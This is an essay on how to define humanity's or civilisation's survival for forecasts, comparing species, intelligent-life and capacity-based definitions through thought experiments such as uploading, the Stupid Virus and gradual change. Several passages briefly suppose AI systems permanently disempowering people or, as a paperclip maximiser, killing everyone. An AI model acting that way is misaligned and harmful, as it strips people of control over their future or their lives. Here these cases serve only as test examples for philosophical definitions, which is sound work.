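# How to define the survival of humanity or civilisation when both are expected to change

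## Why a probability of survival needs a definition first

Philosophers, researchers who study very large risks, and forecasters on public prediction sites all estimate humanity's chance of surviving. They usually give a percentage chance for an outcome over a set period, such as humans going extinct before 2100 or civilisation lasting another thousand years. Many of them also expect humans to change a great deal over the same period through technology or evolution, or to be replaced by machines. This makes the percentage hard to interpret, because it depends on whether humanity counts as having survived if those who exist at the end differ greatly from people alive today.

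Suppose that by 2090 everyone has chosen to become an upload (a mind copied or transferred from a biological brain to a computer) and no biological human is left. One forecasting market counts only biological creatures as human, so under its rules this is extinction. Humanity has survived under the definitions of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, which include new kinds of intelligent or moral beings. The philosopher Finneron-Burns considers the same case in *‘Humanity’* and concludes that humanity has ended, even if the machines can do everything that people could.

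People could agree on every fact about 2090, including who uploaded and how well it went, and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. Forecasting sites also differ in how they define survival. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, the market *If humanity survives to 2100 ...* is about how high an estimate of AI risk experts will later think was right for 2023. Under its rules, "humanity" includes any non-biological successors that biological humans voluntarily became. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) focuses on human survival partly because people can agree on what survival means more easily than on wider notions of catastrophe, but it leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations of humans kept running.

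### The basic terms

A survival probability is the probability that a given entity will still exist at a given date, according to a given criterion. The surviving entity might be a species, a population, a civilisation, intelligent life from Earth, or a set of capacities such as reasoning and making art. The persistence criterion is the rule for which changes the entity can go through and still be the same thing. People who publish estimates nearly always give the date, but they often don't specify the entity or the criterion.

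Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster believes the following about the year 2100:

- 5% that a disaster has killed everyone
- 15% that everyone has become an upload
- 30% that biological people live on while AI systems run everything
- 50% that biological people live on and run their own affairs

A forecaster with the same beliefs about the future could give a survival probability of 80% if survival means that biological humans exist, 95% if uploads count as well, and 50% if people must also control what happens to them. Someone who saw the 50% in one article and the 95% in another would probably conclude that one author was far more worried about disasters than the other.

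In biology, "extinction" has a fairly fixed meaning: a species is extinct when its last member has died. For humans, the word has acquired several senses. Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that these senses can lead to conflicting conclusions about which futures would be best. In the Truthdig essay *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres counts at least six types of human extinction and describes two. Terminal extinction happens if our species disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction also requires that our species leave no successors.

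A successor, in this sense, is a being or population that comes after present humans and takes their place, whether by descent, modification or manufacture. Torres's examples are genetically modified humanoids and superintelligent AIs. The uploads of 2090 would be successors too, so that future contains a terminal extinction and no final one. (Strictly, even the terminal extinction depends on "forever". Uploads who kept good genetic records might grow biological humans again in 2150. A survival probability for 2100 ignores that possibility, since it concerns only what exists at the date.)

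Existential catastrophe is a broader idea than extinction, though people often confuse the two. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Potential means what humanity's future could still amount to, and authors measure it in different ways. Bostrom sorted the bad outcomes into four groups. Only "bangs", sudden disasters that end intelligent life, are extinction in the plain sense. In a "crunch", human life continues in some form but can never develop into what Bostrom calls posthumanity. In the other two groups, a posthuman civilisation arises but realises very little of what was possible or valuable.

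One minus the probability of existential catastrophe can be higher or lower than the probability that humans are alive. A crunch is an existential catastrophe in which humans, perhaps billions of them, are still alive, and part of what makes it a catastrophe is that they never change enough. Conversely, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, provided that what replaces the species is intelligent and keeps its potential.

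All of these terms depend on an old distinction between being the same thing and being alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) calls the first numerical identity and the second qualitative identity. A pan that heats up is still the same pan, though it has changed. Two new pans from the same factory are still two pans, even if they are alike in every way you can check. Resemblance therefore doesn't settle whether something has survived. A population of machines built to think and behave exactly as people do might closely resemble humanity without continuing it. Our remote descendants might continue humanity even if they hardly resemble us.

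According to the encyclopedia, Aristotle held that a thing survives changes in its accidental properties and perishes when it loses an essential one. A house is still the same house after it is painted, but it no longer exists once it has burned to ashes. Which properties are essential depends on the kind of thing it is. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between essential and accidental properties is real. Someone defining survival needs to decide which properties to treat as essential, but can do so without settling that debate.

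The related distinction between phase sortals and substance sortals is more directly useful. A sortal is a concept for countable things, such as statues or horses. "Child" is a phase sortal because someone can stop being a child and still exist. A thing can't stop falling under a substance sortal without ceasing to exist. Much of the disagreement over 2090 is about which kind of sortal "human" is. If the surviving entity is the species, it ends when it stops being human. But if the entity is intelligent life from Earth, being human could be a phase, like childhood, after which it continues to exist.

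### How much change people expect

A good deal of evidence, though it varies in quality, suggests that many people do not expect the people of 2100 to be much like the people of today. A loose definition of survival could therefore do harm.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, gave one of the more explicit estimates in 2021. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he put about a two-thirds chance on AI powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future" arriving by 2100. In practice, this meant AI that can automate essentially all the work of speeding up science and technology. If it did arrive, he thought it at least 50% likely that the world would soon afterwards be run by digital people, misaligned AI (systems whose goals are not the ones people wanted), or something else that meant "humans as we know them" were no longer the main force in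 world events. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of at least about one in three.

The two-thirds figure is Karnofsky's own judgement. He also discusses a more cautious method that uses only basic facts, such as how long people have been trying to build such systems and how much effort they have put in. It produced a best estimate of 20% for human-level general AI by 2100. Using that figure, the chance of humans losing their central role is still at least one in ten. Neither figure is a probability of extinction, because humans could stop being the main force in world events by dying out, by becoming digital people, or by living quietly while machines run things. Karnofsky's estimate therefore leaves open whether humanity survives the transition, and answering that requires a definition of survival.

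On Metaculus, a site that pools predictions from volunteers, the user Jgalt asked *Will the human condition change fundamentally before 2100?* Around October 2024, the median answer among 272 forecasters was 99%. The mean was 86.3%, so some of them must have answered far below the median. "Fundamentally" is also broad enough that a forecaster can be nearly sure of such a change without having a particular one in mind. Another question on the site, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), had a combined answer of 1% from about 1,800 forecasters by October 2025. The two figures suggest that forecasters on the site think both fundamental change and human survival are almost certain, which is coherent only if most of the change they have in mind leaves something they would still call human.

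More recent surveys are less lopsided and define what they measure more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panelists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. On average, AI experts gave a 24% chance of an effect comparable to that of agriculture and an 11% chance of one comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, gave 23% and 8.5%. Both groups expected larger effects than they had in the summer of 2025, with superforecasters raising their estimates more. The general public expected smaller effects and had barely changed its estimates.

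Such a scale can't show whether people remain the same species through a change. Agriculture changed how nearly everyone lived, but farmers were still the same species as foragers. The top of the scale, however, is for changes comparable to the arrival of a new kind of creature. The chance of a change on that level within fourteen years is about one in ten, which is high enough that a definition of survival should address it.

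Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* comes closest to covering changes in people themselves. Of more than 300 technology experts canvassed around the start of 2025, 61% expected AI to bring deep or revolutionary change in human capacities and behaviour by 2035. The sample was not random, and experts who expected large changes may well have been more likely to respond, so the result is weak evidence for the size of the change. But the traits the survey covered, such as empathy, a sense of agency and the willingness to think deeply, are close to those some philosophers include in the definition of humanity.

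### Four test futures

A definition can look sensible until someone applies it to a case its author hadn't thought of. Four imagined futures, A to D, are enough to distinguish most of the current definitions from one another.

In future A, a disaster leaves 3,000 people alive. They can feed themselves and have children, and nobody can yet tell whether their descendants will recover. The species still exists, but 3,000 is below the threshold in the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, and some forecasters count a population under 5,000 as extinction in their estimates.

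In Future B, set in 2090, everyone has voluntarily become an upload. This example assumes that the procedure succeeds as Bostrom describes, so each upload keeps the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It leaves open whether any real procedure could do this. Someone who denies that humanity has survived therefore can't cite a technical failure and must give another reason, such as the loss of human bodies.

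In future C, people are well fed and comfortable, the population is stable, and AI systems decide everything. This is disempowerment, a state in which humans live on but no longer decide what happens. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from both extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They note that it could come about through gradual delegation and dependence, without any acute disaster. Handing decisions to machines is not enough to meet their definition, because people might keep the means to take those decisions back, but in future C people have permanently lost those means.

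In future D, our descendants gradually become a different species over a million years, through ordinary reproduction and without any catastrophe. Biologists call this pseudoextinction; it can also be called extinction by transformation. There is no identifiable last human, and no generation in which human parents have children of another species. Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing especially bad here and would not say that humanity had gone extinct. Yet under a definition tied strictly to *Homo sapiens*, humanity goes extinct in future D just as it would in a disaster that killed everyone.

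### The order of the choices

Before estimating a probability of survival, a forecaster has to say what is supposed to survive, because "still exists" has no meaning until it applies to some entity. The next choice is how much that entity can change, which determines whether it survives in future D. The answer for future B then depends on which successors count, if any do. Only after that does it make sense to ask whether the outcome must also be good. People will disagree about this in future C, where the inhabitants are alive and the dispute is about what they have lost. Future A requires a definition of collapse, meaning how far a population and its civilisation can fall before they no longer count as having survived. Once these choices are made, the forecaster can word the question so that a stranger could judge the answer, estimate the probability, and compare it with other people's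 estimates.

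## Choosing what is supposed to survive: the species, humanity or intelligent life

Writers on human survival have four main candidates for what has to survive: the living members of *Homo sapiens*, humanity as something that outlasts its members, intelligent life that began on Earth, and a set of capacities such as reason, culture and moral agency. The choice makes no difference today, because the people now alive satisfy all four. It would matter if people lost the ability to reason, or if minds continued without their bodies.

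### The living members of the species

Most people would probably define humanity as all living human beings. Finneron-Burns starts from this definition, under which humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. People can apply it without agreeing on ethics, since they could agree on whether there were people in 2100 even if they disagreed about whether that world was good. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that a definition tied to the species has objective criteria, whereas no fact could settle a dispute about what "potential" means.

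The boundary of the category "human" is a little unclear. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that we may not feel sure whether to count Neanderthals or australopithecines as human, and expects this problem to be worse in the far future. But nobody has trouble telling which creatures alive today are human.

A more serious complaint is that the definition sets a very low bar. An author interviewed in Nautilus' *The collapse is coming. Will humanity adapt?* expects *Homo sapiens* to survive in some form whatever people do, short of blowing up the planet with nuclear weapons, but is more concerned about the survival of "technologically-dependent humanity". A forecaster who agreed would put the species' survival probability close to 100%, and readers would learn nothing from that estimate about whether cities or hospitals would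 still exist.

Finneron-Burns describes an extreme version of this, which she calls Last Man Standing. A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just about feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. A classical total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare in every life, would prefer this to extinction as long as the survivors' lives were good. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was. She concludes that humanity is over in this case, although humans are not extinct.

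Some of the case's force depends on the date we choose. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that below a "minimum viable population" humans would have too little genetic diversity to persist, and that this minimum may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. Two survivors are far below even the lower figure, so their line would probably die out, and a forecaster asked about a date a few centuries later would then record an ordinary extinction of the species. Before then, biologists might already call the species functionally extinct, a term that the glossary of UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, applies to species whose numbers are so low that they no longer have any functional importance.

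In the remaining version, a few hundred people survive for thousands of years with no science and hardly any culture. Anyone who thinks humanity has ended in this case must mean more by "humanity" than the existence of human beings.

The species definition also has the opposite problem, because it counts some welcome futures as extinctions. Torres imagines that over millions of years natural selection turns us into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which is wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we have ever been. *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, so anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the end of the species has to call this a catastrophe. Torres names this the Problem of Good Extinction. It is a problem for someone defining catastrophe, but a forecaster who only wants to know whether the species will exist can accept the result, provided readers don't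 take "extinct" to mean that something terrible happened.

### Humanity as more than its members

Philosophers often write as if humanity were a kind of corporate body. Finneron-Burns finds this in *The Precipice*, where Ord writes that early humans' ability to cooperate let them form "something greater than ourselves" and refers to "our" future and "our" potential. Ord's "our" includes Finneron-Burns, although she was forty when she wrote her paper and expected to live about forty-three more years without making any scientific discoveries or appearing at the Royal Opera House. Humanity in this sense could remain the same thing after everyone now alive had died and others had taken their place, much as a university outlasts its students.

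In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick compares two reasons for sustaining humanity. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. Frick separates the second reason from the first by arguing that cherishing or protecting something doesn't commit you to wanting more instances of it.

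Finneron-Burns asks what "it" refers to. If it is humanity, the remark is odd, since there can only be one humanity, even if groups of people live on separate planets. If it is individual humans, the remark makes sense but implies that we could cherish humans, make no new ones, and let humanity die out. Frick told her that he did not intend this conclusion. She suggests comparing humanity to a forest. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another sphinx, but a forest lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. Protecting it doesn't require planting more forests or enlarging the existing one. Likewise, humanity needs new people to continue, though the comparison leaves open how many people it takes to make a humanity.

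Near the end of his paper, Frick describes a future in which human generations follow one another but each starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. He says that the species survives but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". These people would lack nothing biologically, and any generation might be as clever and musical as we are. Finneron-Burns takes the loss to be their connection to the people before and after them.

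The case makes it plausible that people want to preserve shared memory, among other things, but it is weaker evidence about when humanity ends. Frick says that a lot is lost, but not that everything is, and he doesn't offer a definition of his own. Memory also comes in degrees. Societies have lost scripts, libraries and whole languages, and nobody concludes that humanity ended and began again. A forecaster who chose humanity in this sense would have to say how much memory could be lost before humanity ended, and I doubt that any author has given a usable figure.

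### Earth-originating intelligent life

The best-known definitions in the field come from Bostrom and Ord, and all of them are definitions of catastrophe. A definition of survival has to be extracted from them. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sets the wordings side by side:

- Bostrom's 2002 definition covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or do drastic and lasting damage to its potential.
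- Ten years later he wrote of a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".
- In 2020 Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

The second wording comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), published in *Global Policy* in 2013. It replaces "annihilate" with "premature extinction", meaning extinction before reaching technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. It also adds the word "desirable". Neither wording contains the word "humanity", but Bostrom uses it in his classification of catastrophes, where he defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life.

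Readers have not always kept to the stipulation. As Torres observed in 2015, the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described an existential risk as a threat to "our entire species", and Bostrom's own 2002 paper described it as imperilling "humankind as a whole". People were therefore using "existential risk" with two definitions, one about the species and one about intelligent life.

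Ord uses "humanity" in his definition, but says the term should include new kinds of moral agents if we give rise to them. He starts from humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and without them the world would lose the capacity to push towards what is best or just.

Bostrom and Ord would agree about most futures, but their criteria differ. An AI system that planned brilliantly but could not respond to moral reasons might count as Earth-originating intelligent life, if a machine can be alive, but it would not be one of Ord's moral agents. Or suppose that people die out and that, ten million years later, the descendants of raccoons develop language and ethics. They would fit Bostrom's phrase because they originated on Earth, but they would not fit Ord's because we did not give rise to them. When Bostrom discusses a new intelligent species that might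 fill the niche left by "an extinct humanity", he seems to use "humanity" in its everyday sense, because under his own definition the new species would count as humanity.

Bostrom avoids defining survival in terms of the species because he sees no grounds for thinking that the biologists' concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". He argues that if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently ruling out such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe.

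This is a good argument that the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be bad, but it doesn't show that humanity would still exist. Bostrom doesn't need to show that, because he is defining a class of risks, and he treats risk as depending on a judgement about what would be bad. Someone who wants to establish whether humanity survived before judging whether that was good can't use his definition unchanged.

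### How Greaves gets from one definition to the other

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows how each part of an intelligent-life definition comes to be included. She starts with the simplest proposal, that an existential catastrophe is "the extinction of the human species", and ends with "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

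She adds "premature" because humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. An extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. A survival probability doesn't need the word because it is already the probability of surviving to a given date.

Greaves next replaces the survival of the species with the survival of its important properties. She names two that make humans special among the species now on Earth. The first is an unusually high capacity for well-being, which she puts under sentience. The second is the intelligence that produced technology, huge rises in population and living standards, and a realistic prospect of settling space. She argues that if something else with both properties took over as the dominant species, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial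 point of view. Her examples are genetically enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligence, and a competitor species that had mutated.

That gives "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", but "on Earth" should also be changed, to "Earth-originating". If the planet became uninhabitable after people had built good lives elsewhere, their absence from Earth shouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, because physical location has no intrinsic moral importance. The definition still needs to mention Earth, though. If all life from Earth died out, an unrelated civilisation flourishing in another galaxy wouldn't make our loss any smaller.

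Greaves's wording differs from Bostrom's mainly in requiring sentience. A civilisation of machines that did science but had no experiences could be intelligent life from Earth, but it would fail Greaves's test. She weakens the requirement in a footnote, where she says that it need not be an existential catastrophe either if non-sentient AI wiped out humanity and then created large numbers of beings of another kind who had very good lives.

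The footnote matters to anyone who wants to turn Greaves's definition into a question with a date. In her story there is a period, perhaps a long one, when no intelligent and sentient life from Earth exists. A forecaster asked about a date in that period would have to answer that such life had not survived, even though Greaves might see no catastrophe in the history as a whole. She is mainly interested in how much welfare the future contains, and uses the entity in her definition as a stand-in for that. She moves on to broader definitions because extinction leaves out futures, such as a permanent collapse, that might be about as bad.

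### Killed by our own successors

The intelligent-life definitions have their own counterexample, which Torres calls the Problem of Bad Extinction. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a supercomputer, where it runs far faster than a brain. It copies itself into a large population, and the copies all inherit the extremist's beliefs. They improve themselves until they are as far above us as we are above guinea pigs. They kill every human being, then colonise the cosmos, enjoy extraordinary economic growth and live happily from then on.

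Earth-originating intelligent life has survived this, and it has realised its potential by the measures that many transhumanists use (technology, growth, expansion). No existential catastrophe has therefore occurred under Bostrom's 2002 wording. Yet Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is largely about how to prevent our creations from destroying us.

A defender could point to the word "desirable" in the later wording and say that a cosmos full of murderous zealots is not a desirable development. That may well be right, but the defender would be conceding that the entity has survived and objecting only that the outcome is bad. A forecaster who included this outcome in the probability of survival would be reporting it as a success, which very few readers would expect.

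Torres tentatively proposes defining the group at risk as "our current population or any future population that we care about". This resolves both counterexamples, because we would be glad to become *Gedanken experimentus* and don't want the extremists to replace us. But it does so only by making the definition depend on which populations we care about. Two forecasters who cared about different populations could look at the same facts in 2100 and disagree about whether anything had survived, and preventing that kind of disagreement is the main reason to write a definition.

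A definition based on the survival of intelligent life must also say how much intelligence is enough. Torres asks about a long volcanic winter that kills every human and spares the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are intelligent by most standards. If their survival doesn't count as the survival of intelligent life, the definition needs a threshold, and the obvious way to set one is to list the abilities that people have and chimpanzees lack.

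### A set of capacities

Frick writes that what is special about humanity includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and scientific knowledge. Finneron-Burns tests how much these matter with a thought experiment about the Stupid Virus, which spreads across the world and removes people's ability to reason. Those who catch it are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer manage complex language, and they make no art, music or discoveries. In another version, people lose their intelligence because they depend so heavily on technology.

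If the Stupid Virus ends humanity, then humanity must consist of more than human bodies. I find this the most convincing of Finneron-Burns's cases. It also fits a position that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984, held by people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. Finneron-Burns points out that these people should think the virus no better than extinction, because it ends all three.

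Finneron-Burns's Hell on Earth case is less persuasive. In it, every human life is wretched, perhaps because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government, and she suspects that most of us would not consider humanity to have survived. But people in terrible conditions still think, talk, mourn and tell jokes, and many have lived in such conditions without anyone doubting that they were part of humanity. The case supports the weaker claim that survival of this kind might not be worth having. She herself recognises, when discussing Frick's claim that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", that flourishing might be part of what humanity is or only part of what gives humanity its value. She eventually includes flourishing in the definition, but Hell on Earth doesn't give her much reason to.

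In Finneron-Burns's last case, all minds have moved to machines, or AI systems have become conscious without being copied from human minds. These beings reason, make discoveries, have a culture and feel emotions. They may live longer than we do and have more free time. If humanity is just a set of capacities, it has survived even though no human beings are left. She remarks that the philosophers who accept this seem to be concerned only about what humans have or could do, not about humans themselves.

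### Does Finneron-Burns show that bodies matter?

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity means human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. This definition is demanding because all the parts must be present. The four main options give roughly the following results when applied to her cases and Frick's.

| Case | Living *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Capacities, in any body | Finneron-Burns's definition |
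|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | survives | survives | doubtful | ended |
| Stupid Virus | survives | ended, unless the bar for intelligence is low | ended | ended |
| Hell on Earth | survives | survives | survives | ended |
| Everyone an upload | ended | survives | survives | ended |
| Generations with no memory of earlier ones | survives | survives | mostly survives | doubtful |

A forecaster who adopted her definition would get a lower survival probability, perhaps much lower, than one who required only human bodies. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance that human bodies exist in 2100, a 90% chance that reason and culture survive if they do, and an 80% chance that people flourish if both hold. Multiplying the three gives about 68%.

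The part about bodies matters most, since it separates her from Bostrom and Ord, and she openly acknowledges that it needs a justification. She writes that anyone who says intelligence matters only in human bodies has to explain what is so special about human bodies. A definition that includes human bodies still needs that explanation.

Finneron-Burns takes her explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished objective from subjective value. It may make no objective difference whether humans or robots do science, but it might still matter to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind. She offers this as a possibility, without arguing for it at length. Her conclusion rests on the claim that the definition "reflects what many consider to be unique and valuable about humanity". Elsewhere she writes that she suspects many would share a reaction, or that most people probably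 would, but the paper cites no survey.

She guesses that many people think bodies matter and sketches one reason they might be justified in thinking so, but she doesn't show that they are right. This may matter less for her purpose than it seems to, because a definition of an everyday word has to fit how people use it. If nearly everyone would call the upload future the end of humanity, that is a reason to define the word her way, even if philosophers can't justify the attitude behind it. But whether people would call it that is an empirical question, and surveying a sample of readers would give better evidence than a philosopher's sense of what most people would say.

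Kinship is also an uncertain guide to uploads, the case she wants it for. They would include people's own parents and friends, with their memories intact, and many of us might feel closer to them than to a stranger born with a human body five hundred years from now. Kinship gives a stronger reason to exclude AI systems with no human original, so a definition based on it might well exclude those systems but include uploads.

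### Which extinctions each definition would pick up

Torres treats three kinds of human extinction as the ones that matter for debates about AI. Terminal extinction means that the species disappears forever, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) defines normative extinction as the case where we do have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

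The simplest example is a new species of genetically modified posthumans that arises within a generation or two, after which the last *Homo sapiens* die out. This extinction is terminal but not final, because *Homo sapiens* leaves successors. Humanity has survived under a capacity-based definition but not under a species-based one. If there were no successors, the extinction would also be final, and humanity would be gone under both definitions.

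Normative extinction is harder to detect. In one of Torres's examples, machines replace us and do everything we do, including writing poetry and hanging out at the bar, but have no conscious experience. Someone counting members of the species would correctly find that none were left, but would find the same in the case of the happy posthumans. Someone checking for capacities would notice a problem only if consciousness was on the list. Neither Frick's list nor Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes it.

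In another example, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills everyone for their atoms. Torres classes this as terminal and normative extinction but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. Most lists of capacities would rule out counting the AI as humanity's survival, since it has no art and no sensitivity to moral reasons, but a test of intelligence alone would not.

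The Stupid Virus case fits the typology badly. *Homo sapiens* survives, so this is neither terminal nor final extinction, and it is normative extinction only if we call later generations of the same species our successors. A species-based definition would not count it as extinction at all, which is the best argument for including at least some capacities in the definition.

In a later article, Torres explains that two people who leave all this unstated can both say they oppose human extinction and still want opposite things. One hopes to preserve *Homo sapiens*, while the other would be content for a superior successor to replace it.

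### Choosing by what the number is for

Mogensen argues that what should survive depends on why we are interested in survival, so he doesn't try to find one correct entity. He imagines a future with no human organisms but billions upon billions of emulated minds, derived from scans of people who lived in the distant past, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many of us would find this very different in value from what we usually picture as human extinction.

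Someone who, like Frick, wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will naturally require descendants to resemble present people mentally and physically, and will exclude radically alien descendants. Someone who cares mainly about the values that govern the future can accept any amount of strangeness in bodies and minds, provided that our descendants "become alien for the right reasons". Their definition of survival would therefore concern how values changed.

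For people who hold what Torres calls equivalence views, none of the four entities is quite what matters. They think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way to it, so the end of the species would not be bad at all if it came about because everyone freely chose to have no children. They need to know how an extinction would happen, and a survival probability doesn't include that information, whichever entity it is about.

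Mogensen also notes that hard cases are less likely when the date is nearer, and that the end of humanity in any concrete sense is then more likely to be the end of *Homo sapiens* too. For a forecast about 2030, the choice of entity hardly matters. This is less clear for 2100, because Karnofsky's estimates imply at least about a one in three chance that humans as we know them will lose their central role around then.

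In Future A, which has 3,000 survivors, the species has survived. So has Earth-originating intelligent life, although whether it has kept its potential depends on a recovery that nobody can yet predict. The survivors can reason, argue and teach their children songs, so they have the basic capacities even if most of science has gone. Finneron-Burns counts Last Man Standing as the end of humanity because so few people are unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific and cultural progress. It is unclear whether 3,000 people could do so. Biology doesn't settle the question either, because 3,000 is well inside the range of 150 to 40,000 for a minimum viable population. Someone applying her definition in 2100 might have to wait a century to learn whether humanity had survived to that date.

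Future B, where everyone has become an upload, can be judged immediately. The example stipulates that the uploads keep their consciousness, skills and values, so they meet Greaves's requirement of sentience and should also meet Ord's requirement of moral agency. If uploading had removed consciousness without anyone noticing, humanity as Greaves defines it would have ended, while the entity Bostrom defines would arguably have continued. Since the uploads are conscious, only a definition that requires a human body would count humanity as extinct. A forecaster can choose that definition simply because the question is about the biological species, without having to argue that bodies are valuable. The forecaster would need that argument only to claim that the people of 2090 have lost something by giving up their bodies.

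## Deciding how much gradual change the surviving thing can go through

Someone who has chosen an entity still has to decide how much it can change and remain the same thing. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses two examples to show that different kinds of thing can survive different amounts of change, so the size of a change doesn't settle whether something survives it. A Camberwell Beauty is the same animal as an egg, a caterpillar, a chrysalis and a butterfly. But an artist who reworks a self-portrait into a portrait of his father destroys the self-portrait, even though the two pictures look far more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly.

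### Four persistence criteria

A forecaster can choose among four rules for deciding whether a later population continues the present one:

- Unbroken descent: a line of parents and children with no gap connects the two populations, however much the line has changed.
- Overlapping chain: a series of intermediate populations connects the two, and each keeps at least a set share of the traits of the one just before it.
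- Direct resemblance: the later population has at least a set share of the traits that the starting population had.
- Essential feature: the later population still has one named trait, such as the ability to reason, whatever else it has lost.

Descent and chain criteria can give different results when change is fast. If engineers designed a generation of children who shared only a tenth of their parents' traits, descent would be unbroken, but humanity would have ended under most chain criteria.

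The tests of resemblance and essential features only compare two populations, so a population with no connection to us could pass either test by being similar enough. Many philosophers of biology would object. In Hull's *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), species are historical entities, each with its own place in space and time, rather than classes that anything with the right properties can join. On this view, animals on another planet that looked exactly like tigers would not be tigers. According to *Of Endlings*, an essay on the philosophy blog Extinct, most philosophers of biology now think of species this way.

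It is less clear that descent must be unbroken. Philosophers of biology long thought it incoherent to bring back an extinct species, but in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, Slater and Clatterbuck find the objections inconclusive and prefer a view that allows it. Parfit gives the example of a watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view, the watch stopped existing and then existed again. If uploads used stored DNA to grow biological humans sixty years after the last one had died, a forecaster could say the same of *Homo sapiens*, but would need to have allowed for this in the definition.

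### Ten steps

If a society replaces a tenth of its traits every century, loses old and new traits at the same rate, and never recovers a lost trait, it will have 90% of its original traits after one century and 81% after two. After ten centuries, it will have about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power).

The society has survived under a chain criterion that requires each century to keep 90% of the traits of the century before, but not under a resemblance criterion that requires it to keep half of its original traits. It had 53% of those traits after the sixth step and 48% after the seventh, so by the second criterion it ended at the seventh step.

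If survival requires keeping an essential feature, whether something survives depends on which of its traits last. If all traits were equally fragile, a single named trait would have a 35% chance of lasting ten steps. Finneron-Burns's definition names four traits (human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing), and the chance of keeping all four would be about 1.5% if they were independent. Real traits aren't equally fragile, and a society would presumably lose a style of clothing long before it lost the ability to reason. Still, adding a trait to a definition never raises the probability of survival.

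The example also shows that resemblance, unlike being the same thing, is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever A has it to B and B has it to C, A also has it to C. The society at step six has 53% of the traits it started with, and the society at step twelve has 53% of the traits from step six, but only 28% of the original traits remain at step twelve. With a threshold of one half, the society passes the test from the start to step six and from step six to step twelve, but fails it from the start to step twelve.

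A resemblance criterion therefore gives different answers depending on the starting point. Someone at step three who measured resemblance to their own society would say it ended at step ten, while someone from the beginning would say step seven. They could agree on the whole history, and neither would be mistaken.

The threshold is arbitrary too. A 60% threshold would put the end at the fifth step, and a 40% threshold would put it at the ninth. Nothing dramatic happens at the seventh step, when the society loses about 5% of its original traits, fewer than at the first. Philosophers call this difficulty the sorites problem, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap.

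Parfit deals with heaps by stipulating a boundary, for example that ten grains make a heap and nine do not. He adds that a stipulated boundary can't justify treating the cases on either side very differently. A forecaster can likewise use one half as the cutoff for resolving a question yes or no, but it would be strange to consider step seven much worse than step six.

Chain criteria avoid a fixed starting point, but someone has to choose how long each step is. The society above keeps 90% of itself over a century but only 35% over a millennium, so a chain that requires one half at each step holds if the steps are centuries and breaks if they are millennia. A generation is a reasonable step for a species, but a natural step for a society is harder to identify.

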